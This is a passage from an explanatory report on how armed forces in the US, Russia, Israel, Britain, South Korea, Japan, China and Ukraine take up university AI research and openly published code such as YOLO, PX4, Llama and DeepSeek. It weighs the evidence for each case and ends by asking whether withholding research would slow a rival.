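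The evidence for universities' contributions to these flights varies, but two are well documented because the institutions worked under ACE. Johns Hopkins APL wrote the framework that let different teams' programs run on the X-62A, as it explains in *AI-Piloted Aviation*, and supplied one of the programs. The University of Iowa flew small L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physical reactions, to help researchers judge whether the pilots trusted the AI.

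Whether Berkeley's algorithm reached the X-62A is much less certain. Pope and colleagues document its use in a simulator, but Lockheed Martin was not among the four suppliers of the 2022 programs, and DARPA did not disclose how those programs learned to fly. Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021, as The War Zone reported in *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, so a descendant of Heron's winning program may well have flown, though this is only an inference from the company's ownership. Even if the aircraft did use soft actor-critic, that would not show that Pentagon money paid for its invention.

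The clearest link from a university algorithm to a flight began in 2022, when a joint team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became a late entrant to ACE. The team brought a liquid time-constant network, a kind of neural network whose reaction speed changes with what it is sensing. MIT researchers had already used such a network to steer through a field from camera images. Gregory Search's *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the team had the network flying a real aircraft autonomously within six months, while other ACE work could take years. The aircraft was presumably the X-62A. Search is an Air Force test pilot with a professional interest in faster development, but he makes a specific claim about a named algorithm, and the public record offers less than that for most of the other programs.

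### What followed the X-62A

The X-62A is a test aircraft, so its flights are evidence that the military has taken up the research, but not that it has fielded it. According to Search, the aircraft lacks much of what an air force would need in a war. It received complete data about its opponent in fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could deliver megabits of data every second, some of it wrong. The opponents were cooperative, and the tests covered only air-to-air combat. ACE also took tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of specialists, whereas the Air Force wants more than a thousand uncrewed "collaborative combat aircraft" to fly alongside its fighters.

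Two other efforts are meant to fill part of the gap. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme covers research on fights between several aircraft with incomplete information. The Air Force's VENOM programme plans to use F-16s with their operational equipment as flying test beds, so that the software has to work from real sensor data. Search expected both to use lessons from ACE, which would be harder to trace than reused algorithms.

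Some of the work now goes back to universities. Search's paper introduces Tunnel, a free training program with fewer than 300 lines of code, in which a reinforcement-learning agent must fly a simulated F-16 down a tunnel without hitting the walls. It is meant to give machine learning researchers a realistic fighter to practise on without the cost and restrictions of a defence contractor's simulator.

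### A partnership and a spin-out

The MIT team came from the Department of the Air Force–MIT Artificial Intelligence Accelerator, a partnership begun in 2019 in which Air Force personnel work with university researchers throughout. Under a conventional grant, the professor writes papers and the service has to notice them. The closer collaboration probably helps to explain how a new kind of network got from a laboratory to a cockpit in half a year. The accelerator also spent two weeks in August 2025 teaching AI to students, pilots and technicians at the Test Pilot School, including some from the drone, bomber and F-35 communities (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025, *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*). Teaching the Air Force what to ask for may help both sides more than any single algorithm.

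Other research reaches the military through companies that researchers start. Avik De and Gavin Kenneally, who had worked on legged robots as doctoral students at the University of Pennsylvania, co-founded Ghost Robotics in 2015. The company sells a four-legged robot, about the size of a large dog, that carries cameras and other sensors over rough ground. By 2021 the Air Force was using these robots to patrol the perimeter of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The same year another company mounted a rifle on one of the robots and exhibited it at an Army trade show.

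At Tyndall the military fielded the system, and the founders' careers are stronger evidence of a link to a university than a citation would be. The case is weaker evidence about machine learning, because their early robots were notable mainly for the design of their legs and motors. A spin-out can also pass to owners outside the country that paid for its founders' training. In 2024 LIG Nex1, a South Korean arms maker, completed its purchase of a 60 per cent stake in the company.

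### The 2026 defence act

Congress added two more channels in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 222 concerns Catalyst Pathfinder, an Army programme in which soldiers describe a problem and work with university researchers and small businesses to solve it. Section 224 allows the Pentagon to set up AI institutes at universities.

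Section 222 of the act puts an existing programme, Catalyst Pathfinder, into law. The programme was in its fifth year by July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army’s Catalyst, Pathfinder, Accelerating FORCE programs drive Soldier-led innovation, operational transformation* (2026). The Army counted more than 1,800 submissions from soldiers and 26 funded projects, with 36 academic and small-business partners.

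The programme has moved some university work into use very quickly. Auburn University engineers and members of the 75th Ranger Regiment designed bolt-on stretcher mounts and communications equipment for a light vehicle, and the Army reports that soldiers now use them on real missions. North Carolina A&T State University worked with Special Forces on an encrypted transponder that identifies friendly drones. Neither is described as machine learning. The Army's examples include one AI tool, which manages radio frequencies, but it came from a sister programme and the Army names no university partner for it. The Army says this tool made frequency management 600 per cent more efficient during exercises, but does not explain how it measured this.

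The institutes are less certain to be established. Agarwal writes that section 224 "directs" the secretary of defence to establish one or more of them, but under the text that AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224* (2025), the secretary "may" do so. An institute would receive money for five years, renewable once. It could use the money to prepare datasets, build facilities for testing AI systems before the armed forces use them, give researchers access to computers, and help turn research into defence products. A single institute could therefore handle most of the steps between a basic-research grant and a prototype.

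In the statement *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence into Law* (2025), Senator John Cornyn, one of the politicians behind the section, describes an institute at a senior military college, one of a handful of American institutions that combine ordinary degrees with military training. But the law lets any American university that does research for the Pentagon apply, alone or in a consortium, and the Pentagon has to choose by competitive review.

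The Pentagon does not appear to have opened an institute under section 224 so far. The section is optional and provides no money, because a defence authorisation act sets policy and spending limits while separate appropriations decide what the Pentagon can spend, as the lobbying firm Lewis-Burke notes in its *Defense Policy Update*. In the same act, Congress also asked for a study of whether the Pentagon should help universities build secure facilities and networks on campus, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. Universities that built them could keep restricted projects on campus for longer, and outsiders would see less of what became of the research.

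## What happens in Russia, Israel, Britain, South Korea and Japan?

Other armed forces get machine learning from universities in much the same ways. Russia's defence ministry gives universities contracts, and Israel's army pays recruits to take science degrees. In South Korea, an arms maker opened a laboratory with a university and provoked an international boycott. Japan's defence ministry has spent a decade trying to persuade universities to take its money, and in 2026 a record number of them applied for it.

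### Russia, Israel and Britain

In August 2022 the US State Department imposed sanctions on the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), a leading technical university that hosts one of Russia's national AI centres. The department said MIPT had developed a reconnaissance drone for the Russian military, won defence ministry contracts and worked with the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's rough equivalent of DARPA. If true, this is military uptake, but the evidence is a short accusation by an opposing government, which gave no value for the contracts and did not mention machine learning. The same round of sanctions covered Skoltech, a graduate university that MIT had helped to found, over its work for Russian makers of tanks and aircraft. MIT had ended the partnership the day after Russia invaded Ukraine that February.

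Russia also uses conscription. Since 2013 some science graduates have spent their year of service in "scientific companies", military units that do research instead of ordinary duties. Several of these units work at Era, a military research campus that opened on the Black Sea coast in 2018 and whose fields include AI.

Israel goes further and chooses its scientists before they have a degree. Through Talpiot, a programme that began in 1979, the army selects a few dozen recruits a year and pays for them to study physics, mathematics and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They then serve for about six years, mostly in research and development, and many later join defence firms or start companies. This is good evidence of very deliberate contact, but a degree is weak evidence of which research its holder later uses. The army has certainly fielded AI. In 2024 The Guardian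 reported that Unit 8200, its signals-intelligence unit, had developed Lavender, a system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army disputed this and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Unit 8200 recruits people with this sort of training, but that does not show that Lavender came from university research.

In Britain the defence ministry often funds university research jointly with a civilian funder. The ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council have jointly funded the University Defence Research Collaboration, in which groups at Edinburgh, Heriot-Watt and other universities work on signal processing. Much of this work involves picking targets out of noisy sensor data, increasingly with machine learning. It counts as uptake because the ministry is paying for research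 it wants, though the work is far from use on any ship or aircraft. Dstl also publishes Stone Soup, free software for tracking moving objects, which university researchers help to write.

A government can push academics towards defence without giving them a defence contract, as Britain did with the Alan Turing Institute. Five universities and the same research council founded the institute in 2015 as a national centre for data science. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to ask the institute to put defence and national security first. He added that the government might review its long-term funding of £100 million over five years. The institute's chief executive resigned that September.

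### South Korea: the KAIST boycott

KAIST is South Korea's best-known science university. In February 2018 it opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with Hanwha Systems, part of one of the country's largest arms-making groups. Fortune (2018) cited local media reports that the centre planned to finish AI software for armed quadcopters, missiles and uncrewed submarines before 2019.

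Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a protest by AI researchers in 30 countries. In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they promised to "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The more than 50 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and, according to Crowder (2018), Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Walsh timed the letter for the week before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute (2018), he hoped it would make the talks more urgent.

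The signatories also objected to Hanwha itself. They said the company had developed cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and an autonomous "sentry" robot, the SGR-A1.

KAIST responded before the letter was due to come out, because a journalist had already asked it for comment. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, Shin said he was "saddened" by the threat and promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He also wrote to each signatory. He described the centre's aims as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and said KAIST would educate researchers and give advice. The Korea Times (2018) listed four projects: an AI-based command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, aircrew training and object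 tracking. Shin's list does not include the command system or object tracking, which sound the most military of the four.

Walsh described the reply as a success, consulted the other signatories and called off the boycott within days. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* quotes him as accepting a "clear commitment".

KAIST does not seem to have given up much. Its statement to the press ruled out weapons without meaningful human control but left all four projects in place, and none of the four is a weapon. The wording also left room for technology that could later be used in such weapons. A program that tracks objects to help a person aim a gun can also aim the gun without the person. KAIST promised nothing on behalf of Hanwha, whose engineers could presumably put an algorithm from the centre into a product of their own, and the signatories had no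 right to inspect anything. They did get a public promise from a university president, which KAIST's staff and students can quote if the centre ever breaks it.

KAIST and Hanwha continued to work together. In 2021 Hanwha announced a space research centre at KAIST and promised to fund it with 10 billion won, or roughly $9 million.

The sentry robot in the signatories' complaint is a better example of university research reaching the field than the joint centre, which is evidence only of contact between a university and an arms company. Samsung Techwin built the robot, reportedly with Korea University in Seoul, before Hanwha bought the company in 2015. It uses cameras and pattern recognition to spot intruders, and South Korea tested it on the border with the North around 2010.

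### Japan's research fund

Japanese scientists had gone further than the KAIST signatories by renouncing all military research. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that they would never take part in research for the purpose of war, and repeated the pledge in 1967.

In 2015 Japan's defence ministry opened a fund to bring civilian scientists back into defence research. It invites universities, public institutes and companies to propose basic research on themes the ministry chooses, and a panel of outside academics picks the winners. According to the ministry's leaflet for applicants, *安全保障技術研究推進制度のご案内*, the aim is to spot promising technology early and so secure Japan's technological superiority. The leaflet rules out research that seeks knowledge purely for its own sake.

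The Science Council responded in 2017 with a statement that expressed strong concern about the fund and reaffirmed both earlier pledges. Its statements do not bind universities, but many decided not to apply.

The table's figures to 2025 come from *公募要領 説明資料* (2026), a guide for applicants published by ATLA, the ministry's procurement agency. The 2026 figures come from *大学と軍事研究* (2026), an editorial in the Shinano Mainichi Shimbun, a Nagano newspaper, except for the budget, which is ATLA's figure for the government's draft. "University" refers only to the project leader's employer, and includes technical colleges and shared research institutes.

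| Year | Budget (billion yen) | University applications | All applications | University awards | All awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 109 | 4 | 9 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 44 | 5 | 10 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 104 | 0 | 14 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 73 | 3 | 20 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 101 | 3 | 21 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 120 | 2 | 21 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 91 | 5 | 23 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 102 | 1 | 24 |
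| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 119 | 5 | 23 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 203 | 8 | 25 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 340 | 20 | 49 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 560 | 30 | 47 |

Most of the fall in university applications came between 2015 and 2016, although The Asia Business Daily's *Not Conducting War Technology Research* dates it from the 2017 statement. One reason for the early fall may be that only four of the 58 university proposals in the first year won funding. The statement probably did more to keep applications low afterwards, when universities submitted only about ten a year even though the budget was some 17 times larger than in 2016.

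ATLA has tried to address the scientists' objections through the fund's rules. It promises in its guide not to restrict publication, give researchers secret information or classify their results. The reviewers do not consider whether a project could lead to defence equipment. Each project has an ATLA adviser, who may not change the plan against the researcher's wishes, and award winners have no duty to join later defence work.

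These promises protect the researcher's freedom but do not keep the research out of weapons, which is what the 1950 pledge was about. A diagram in the same guide shows the fund near the start of defence technology development and, further along, a "bridging" research programme that looks for promising results from basic science and develops them for defence. ATLA can therefore pick up a published result whether or not the scientist who wrote it wants to continue. Atsushi Sunami of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Tokyo think tank, made a similar point to The Asia Business Daily, citing missile-detecting radar and submarine-tracking sensors among the technologies in ATLA's plans.

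### Why the universities came back

Shinjiro Koizumi, the defence minister, welcomed the 2026 rise in university applications for defence research as proof that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed, according to J-CAST News's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎* (2026). The Nagano editorial attributes the rise to financial pressure. The state has cut its grants to national universities since they became separate corporations in 2004, which the newspaper compares to starving out a besieged town. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) cites both financial pressure and an unstable world.

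Shinshu University, in Nagano, fits either explanation. It had forbidden its staff to apply because their results might have military uses. It reversed the policy in November 2025 and won three awards in the next round, one of them for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. It was one of 11 universities that won for the first time in 2026. The editorial criticizes the university's leaders for rushing the decision past opponents among staff and students, and for not explaining how they vet proposals.

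The fund also became easier to accept. The older awards are commissions from the ministry, but in 2025 it added a type that it presents as support for scientists' own research. The new type made up 14 of the 47 awards in 2026, according to Sputnik's *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet that relays the Japanese news agency Kyodo. The ministry can say it is not buying research with these 14 awards, and they are arguably evidence of contact more than uptake. The other 33 are commissions and count as uptake.

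Another change was a new medical theme, which covers topics such as trauma care and post-traumatic stress. It won 11 awards in its first year, the most of any theme, followed by materials with seven and energy with six. AI comes first on ATLA's list of 23 themes, which also includes the control of several drones at once, but it is very unlikely to have won more than a handful of awards. The rise in applications therefore shows that Japanese universities are more willing to take defence money in general, but it is much weaker evidence about machine learning.

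The Science Council's resistance was weakening too. In 2020 Yoshihide Suga, then prime minister, refused to appoint six scholars the council had nominated as members, and a long dispute about its independence followed. In 2022 the council told the government that it was unrealistic to sort research by whether somebody might divert it to military use. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the council from a state organisation into a special public corporation from October 2026, The Japan Times reported.

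The government said that a separate corporation would be more independent. Six former presidents of the council deplored the law, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025), a news service of the Japanese Communist Party, which voted against it. The service objects in particular that the prime minister will appoint the auditors and evaluators who monitor the council. The Nagano editorial suggests that the change helped applications to spread. At most, the law could have encouraged some of the 2026 applicants. Applications from universities had almost tripled by the time the 2025 round closed in May, before the law passed, and the 2026 round closed five months before it took effect.

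Japan's government now wants to go beyond basic research. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it adopted a strategy for defence-related research with universities and industry, which includes new research bases outside universities by fiscal year 2030. Shimbun Akahata's *武器開発研究 大学に委託* (2026), from the Communist Party's newspaper, reports a different plan. From fiscal year 2027, according to the newspaper, the defence ministry would set defence problems and commission universities to do the early research, and companies would then develop the results for use in weapons. The ministry would also place defence research centres inside universities, modelled on Johns Hopkins APL. The newspaper is campaigning against both ideas, and the ministry still has to get the money into next year's budget.

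### Who pays, who can refuse and what outsiders see

Japanese scientists who take the defence ministry's money must acknowledge it in their papers, so their colleagues and students can see who funded the work. British defence money can be harder to notice when it comes alongside funding from a civilian research council. In South Korea, KAIST's centre tied the university to a company whose customers decide what it builds.

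Japanese researchers can refuse military funding by not applying, and a university can refuse for all its researchers because they need its consent to apply. Refusing becomes harder as other funding shrinks. Israeli recruits have to serve somewhere, and a free degree is a good deal for a gifted 18-year-old. A Russian law of March 2022 punishes people for "discrediting" the armed forces, which makes a public campaign like the one over KAIST dangerous for anyone in Russia. Foreign academics led the KAIST campaign, and they could threaten the university without risking their own jobs or grants.

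Japan also publishes the most about individual awards. ATLA names each project, its leader and the leader's institution, though partner institutions can ask to stay anonymous. A Japanese citizen can find out that a university has taken defence money for an AI project and read the resulting papers. The proposed centres would be much harder to follow because, according to Shimbun Akahata, staff without a security clearance could not enter them.

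## How do militaries use papers and code they did not pay for?

Even if Japanese scientists turn down the defence ministry's money, they can't stop its engineers from using what they publish. The engineers don't need any contact with the scientists to do this, so screening foreign partners does not prevent it.

Licences seldom prevent militaries from using published code. Researchers often release software under open-source terms, which by the standard definition cannot exclude a field of use such as warfare. An author can write a stricter licence, but would struggle to learn of a breach and would find it even harder to sue a foreign army.

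### What a download leaves out

Free code still needs a lot of work before a soldier can rely on it. The first job is usually to find training data. The original version of YOLO, a University of Washington program that finds objects in pictures, recognised 20 kinds of object, including people, cars and boats, but also cats, sofas and potted plants. Its developers reported in *You Only Look Once* (2015) that it struggled with small objects, and most things look small from a drone.

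Ukrainian companies have had to fill this gap quickly. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, describes engineers who start from open vision software and train small models on small sets of images. They gather the images from their own operations or from social media, and the defence ministry lets some firms train on its data inside a protected system. The work is ongoing because both armies put out inflatable tanks and keep changing their camouflage.

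Engineers then have to fit the software to a weapon. ZIR System, a Ukrainian firm, sells a target-finding kit about the size of a bar of soap. It trained the software on openly available data and uses a free autopilot, ArduPilot, but fitting the kit to a new model of drone can take from several weeks to a month. Engineers also have to test the software, because programs that recognise vehicles well in controlled conditions do worse in fog, at night and among buildings.

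The program also needs a computer to run on. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Ukraine's military intelligence says the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can search for and select its own targets. The drone's computer combines a Chinese-made board with a Jetson Orin, a small AI module from the American company Nvidia. Russia could have downloaded vision software for free, but it had to get the module from someone else.

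Users of free code also tend to replace parts of it as they learn what they need. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraines Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025) describes Ukrainian firms that used open-source platforms to build communications equipment. Since 2022, their industry has moved from off-the-shelf parts to proprietary systems because Russian jamming made the ordinary parts inadequate. Publication saves an army the cost of inventing a method, but that may be the smaller part of the total cost.

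### Counting patents and sponsors

Nobody can count military downloads, so researchers have looked for other evidence of military use. The largest study covers computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures and video. For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published the final version in 2025.

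They linked papers to patents with an existing database, and found that over 99 per cent of its links are correct but that it misses about a fifth of the true ones. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of indicators. They also drew 100 random pairs of a paper and a patent citing it, ten for each year of the 2010s, and a team of six read all 200 documents line by line. The table shows how many of the 100 papers and how many of the 100 patents extract each kind of data about people.

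| Kind of data | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35 | 27 |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36 | 38 |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18 | 16 |
| Other traces of people, such as their tastes or status | 1 | 5 |
| Any of these | 90 | 86 |

The totals match those in the journal version, which Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* summarises. Most of the remaining documents referred only to "images" or "objects" without making clear whether these included people.

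The 90 per cent figure covers only papers cited in patents, which are a minority of computer vision research. Kalluri and colleagues also used a broad definition, under which a program that labels the furniture in an office extracts data about a human space. They argue that researchers hide surveillance behind neutral words such as "object", but with a definition this broad, the figure measures how often computer vision involves people at all.

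A narrower definition gives a very different result. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a CSET study, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) looked for six tasks, including face recognition and crowd counting, and found them in about 5.5 per cent of roughly 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They left out general methods such as object detection because these have so many other uses. Their count would therefore exclude YOLO, although its developers tested it on finding people in Picasso's paintings. Under the broader definition, YOLO would almost certainly count as extracting human data. Both choices are defensible. Most of what a military can take from computer vision probably falls between the two definitions, in general methods that were not designed for surveillance but work on people and vehicles.

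Kalluri and colleagues also found that, of the papers that patents cited, surveillance patents cited half of those from the 1990s and 79 per cent of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, though the whole field was growing. Authors in the United States and China wrote the most.

The study measures surveillance and patent citation, not military use. A surveillance patent may belong to a shop-camera company, which may never build the invention. Inventors also cite papers for legal reasons, to show what others had already done, so a citation does not prove that they used the work. An army that adapts a paper in secret has no reason to file a patent. In a commentary that *Nature* ran with the study, Jathan Sadowski wrote of surveillance by "the military, police, and profit-driven corporations", but the study's counts cover surveillance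 as a whole.

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, looked for military ties more directly by checking who sponsors the field's three main conferences. They gathered sponsors from 36 of the 42 meetings held between 2004 and 2024 and removed universities, publishers and others that do not use the technology, leaving 469 companies and research institutes. They searched each sponsor's website, the wider web and six databases of arms and surveillance companies. They labelled 136 sponsors (29 per cent) as military and another 70 (15 per cent) as surveillance. Nearly a third of these 206 sponsors did not advertise the connection.

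In the combined figure of 44 per cent, Lockheed Martin counts the same as a software company with a single defence customer. One researcher did most of the labelling, and both acknowledge that they relied heavily on English-language sources. That reliance may help to explain why they found military ties for 38 per cent of American sponsors but only 9 per cent of Chinese ones. Their history of the conferences also gives some reason to doubt that the field has recently become more military. Over 78 per cent of the few companies that sponsored the largest conference from 2009 to 2011 had military ties, and civilian sponsors have since arrived faster than military ones.

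Sponsorship is evidence of contact between companies and researchers, but not proof that a sponsor used any particular paper. Garcia and Katirai describe one case that comes closer. In 2020 AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company, paid the prizes for a contest to make such systems less biased by sex and skin colour. The prizes totalled €2,000 and helped attract 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. Garcia and Katirai note that the company's main clients include the Israeli authorities, who use its systems in the occupied Palestinian territories, where better accuracy on darker faces would be useful. They do not show that AnyVision adopted any entry, but the contest shows that a company can get academics to work on a problem it cares about for little money.

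### YOLO

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", draws a box around each object it finds in an image. Joseph Redmon, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, developed it with three colleagues and released it in 2015. Its main advantage was speed. *You Only Look Once* reports that YOLO processed 45 images a second, fast enough for live video, while the most accurate version of a leading rival processed seven. Redmon put the source code online.

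The developers acknowledged partial support from the US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and a private award. The Navy's grant gave it no special control over the results, which every other military could use for free.

Redmon was uneasy about this early on. In *YOLOv3*, a jokey technical report on the third version, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) asked what people would do with such programs and noted that the military was a major funder of vision research. They hoped most users were counting zebras or tracking their cats, but said researchers have "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing". In a footnote to the passage on military funding, they disclosed that the Office of Naval Research and Google were paying "the author".

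In February 2020 Redmon tweeted that he had stopped doing computer vision research, saying that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore" (The Decoder, *Well-known AI researcher quits*). He was joining an argument about a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which asked authors to discuss the wider effects of their work (Synced, *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, 2020).

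Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) reported that other developers released a fourth version two months after he left. A company, Ultralytics, released the fifth and eighth versions. Researchers in Taiwan led work on the ninth, and the tenth came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which also sells research to the PLA.

There is good evidence that people adapt YOLO to military tasks. In *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, a 2025 thesis at a Kyiv university, Solovei retrained the smallest form of YOLO version 8 to detect tanks and armoured vehicles on a drone's onboard computer. Solovei combined public sets of labelled images, cleaned them up because their quality was poor, and added civilians and civilian vehicles for ethical reasons. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*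 (2026) cites at least five versions of YOLO. These works show that researchers consider YOLO useful for finding targets, and they would count as uptake if a military-linked body had carried them out.

It is hard to find a weapon in service that has been shown to run YOLO. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers use open vision software in drones at the front, but it does not identify YOLO in the systems it describes in most detail. Ukrainian firms also encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it from a captured drone, which also hides where the software came from.

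### PX4 and Auterion

There is better evidence that militaries have deployed PX4, an autopilot program that keeps a drone stable and flies it along a route. Lorenz Meier began the project that led to it in 2008, during a master's degree at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, because he wanted drones to fly themselves using computer vision. According to Auterion, the company he later co-founded, he recruited 14 fellow students, and the team won a European competition for small autonomous aircraft in 2009. They released their software for anyone to use. In 2011 they rewrote the flight-control program from scratch, and the new program was PX4.

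Dronecode, a non-profit foundation, has looked after the PX4 code since 2014. Auterion was founded in 2017 to sell products and services based on it. When Auterion raised $10 million from investors, ETH Zurich (2018) described the company as its spin-out. So PX4 left the university both as free code and as a business, and only the business has customers who can be identified from its contracts.

Military use of the free code is well documented, though in little detail. Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones*, based on investigations by Swiss public broadcasters, reports that the Israeli army uses PX4 and that investigators have found it in Ukrainian drones. Auterion told the broadcasters that it knew the software was used in conflicts. Dronecode advertises Firestorm, a Californian maker of military drones whose flight controller runs PX4. Firestorm has more than $100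 million in US Air Force contracts. An Air Force contract proves a purchase, not use in combat, but together with the Swiss reporting it is strong evidence that PX4 has reached the field.

Auterion now sells directly to armed forces. *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*, a report in the French trade press, describes a $100 million contract to equip 50,000 Ukrainian drones with software that can follow and strike a target after the radio link fails. Because this software takes over near the end of the flight and does a different job from an ordinary autopilot, the contract is better evidence about the company than about the students' code.

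PX4 is also weaker evidence about machine learning than YOLO, because most of an autopilot is conventional control software. Armies might have done just as well without PX4. ZIR System's kit uses ArduPilot, a rival that grew out of a community of hobbyists. But ArduPilot adopted the Zurich team's system for sending messages between a drone and the ground, so it is no longer easy to name a free autopilot that was developed without any contribution from the university.

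ETH Zurich told the broadcasters that it regretted the use of the software in war but had no legal means to prevent it. The university compared drone makers to phone makers who adapt Google's Android. Swissinfo calls the software's status under export controls a grey area.

### Llama and DeepSeek

An openly released language model, unlike a paper, comes with the expensive training already done. In the most widely reported military adaptation of such a model, a university was among the users.

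In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama 2, a model that the American company Meta had released the year before. The six researchers included people from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and from Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence. They fine-tuned a mid-sized version on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. They wrote that it did better than some models with about 90 per cent of the ability of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but did not explain how they had measured this.

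Meta's licence for Llama banned military use. The company called the PLA's use of Llama unauthorised, but it had no practical way to enforce the ban on models that millions of people could download. A few days later it announced that American defence agencies and contractors could use Llama.

ChatBIT is clear evidence of uptake, because PLA researchers adapted Meta's model and published the result. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service. One of Meta's research leaders dismissed the 100,000 records used to fine-tune it as "a drop in the ocean" beside the text used to train large models. Meta had an interest in playing down the number, and fine-tuning is useful because it needs little data.

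DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models PLA units have requested, released a much stronger model, R1, in January 2025 under a licence that allows any use. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to carry out combat support by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. That comparison doesn't measure the quality of the assessments, and Reuters could not establish whether all the systems it described were working products.

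Chinese military researchers had a good reason to start with Llama in 2023 or 2024, when Meta's models were among the best that anyone could download. The PLA now has a domestic alternative that carries no ban on military use. Withholding Llama would probably have delayed ChatBIT, but it is hard to see how it could have much affected the projects that followed DeepSeek's release.

### Would keeping papers back slow a rival?

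The House Select Committee on the CCP is right that open research is easy to exploit. The main policy question is how much it would slow a rival if American universities withheld some of their research, leaving aside whether a government could lawfully make them do so.

The history of YOLO suggests that withholding research would often delay militaries only briefly. If Redmon and his colleagues had kept their first version secret, engineers who wanted a fast detector could have used a lighter version of the leading rival. *You Only Look Once* reports that the lighter version was almost as accurate as YOLO and processed 18 images a second, compared with YOLO's 45. A separate group published another fast detector, SSD, about six months after YOLO. A navy would have noticed the slower speed, but probably only for a short time.

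In 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. About six months later, two recent graduates of Brown University released a copy they had trained themselves, and OpenAI released the original in November. But OpenAI had described its method, so a laboratory that also kept its method secret could expect a longer lead.

A rival with a large research community of its own is also harder to slow down. Acharya and colleagues found that researchers at Chinese institutions wrote more than a third of English-language computer vision papers between 2015 and 2019, and 56 per cent of those on person re-identification, which means recognising the same person in footage from different cameras. Stanford University's AI Index credits China with 23 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2023, more than any other country, although American institutions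 produced more of that year's 100 most cited papers. An American decision to withhold work would therefore matter most for the most cited research and least in the areas where China already publishes the most.

Withholding papers and code would also hurt friendly users. The student in Kyiv needed the same public code as an engineer in Xi'an, and Americans working on target recognition can use the version of YOLO that Tsinghua University released. If Chinese universities responded by publishing less, the United States would lose some of the research and code it now gets for free.

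The case for secrecy is stronger for what armies add to published methods. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had gained a decisive edge from drones, partly because each side quickly copied the other's commercial and dual-use technology. But CSIS reports that, while an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, encryption makes its AI software much harder to reproduce. The manufacturers who told CSIS this sell encrypted products, but their claim is plausible because the software contains the results of retraining on battlefield images that no outsider has. Keeping such a model secret takes nothing away from open science, since no university would normally have published it.

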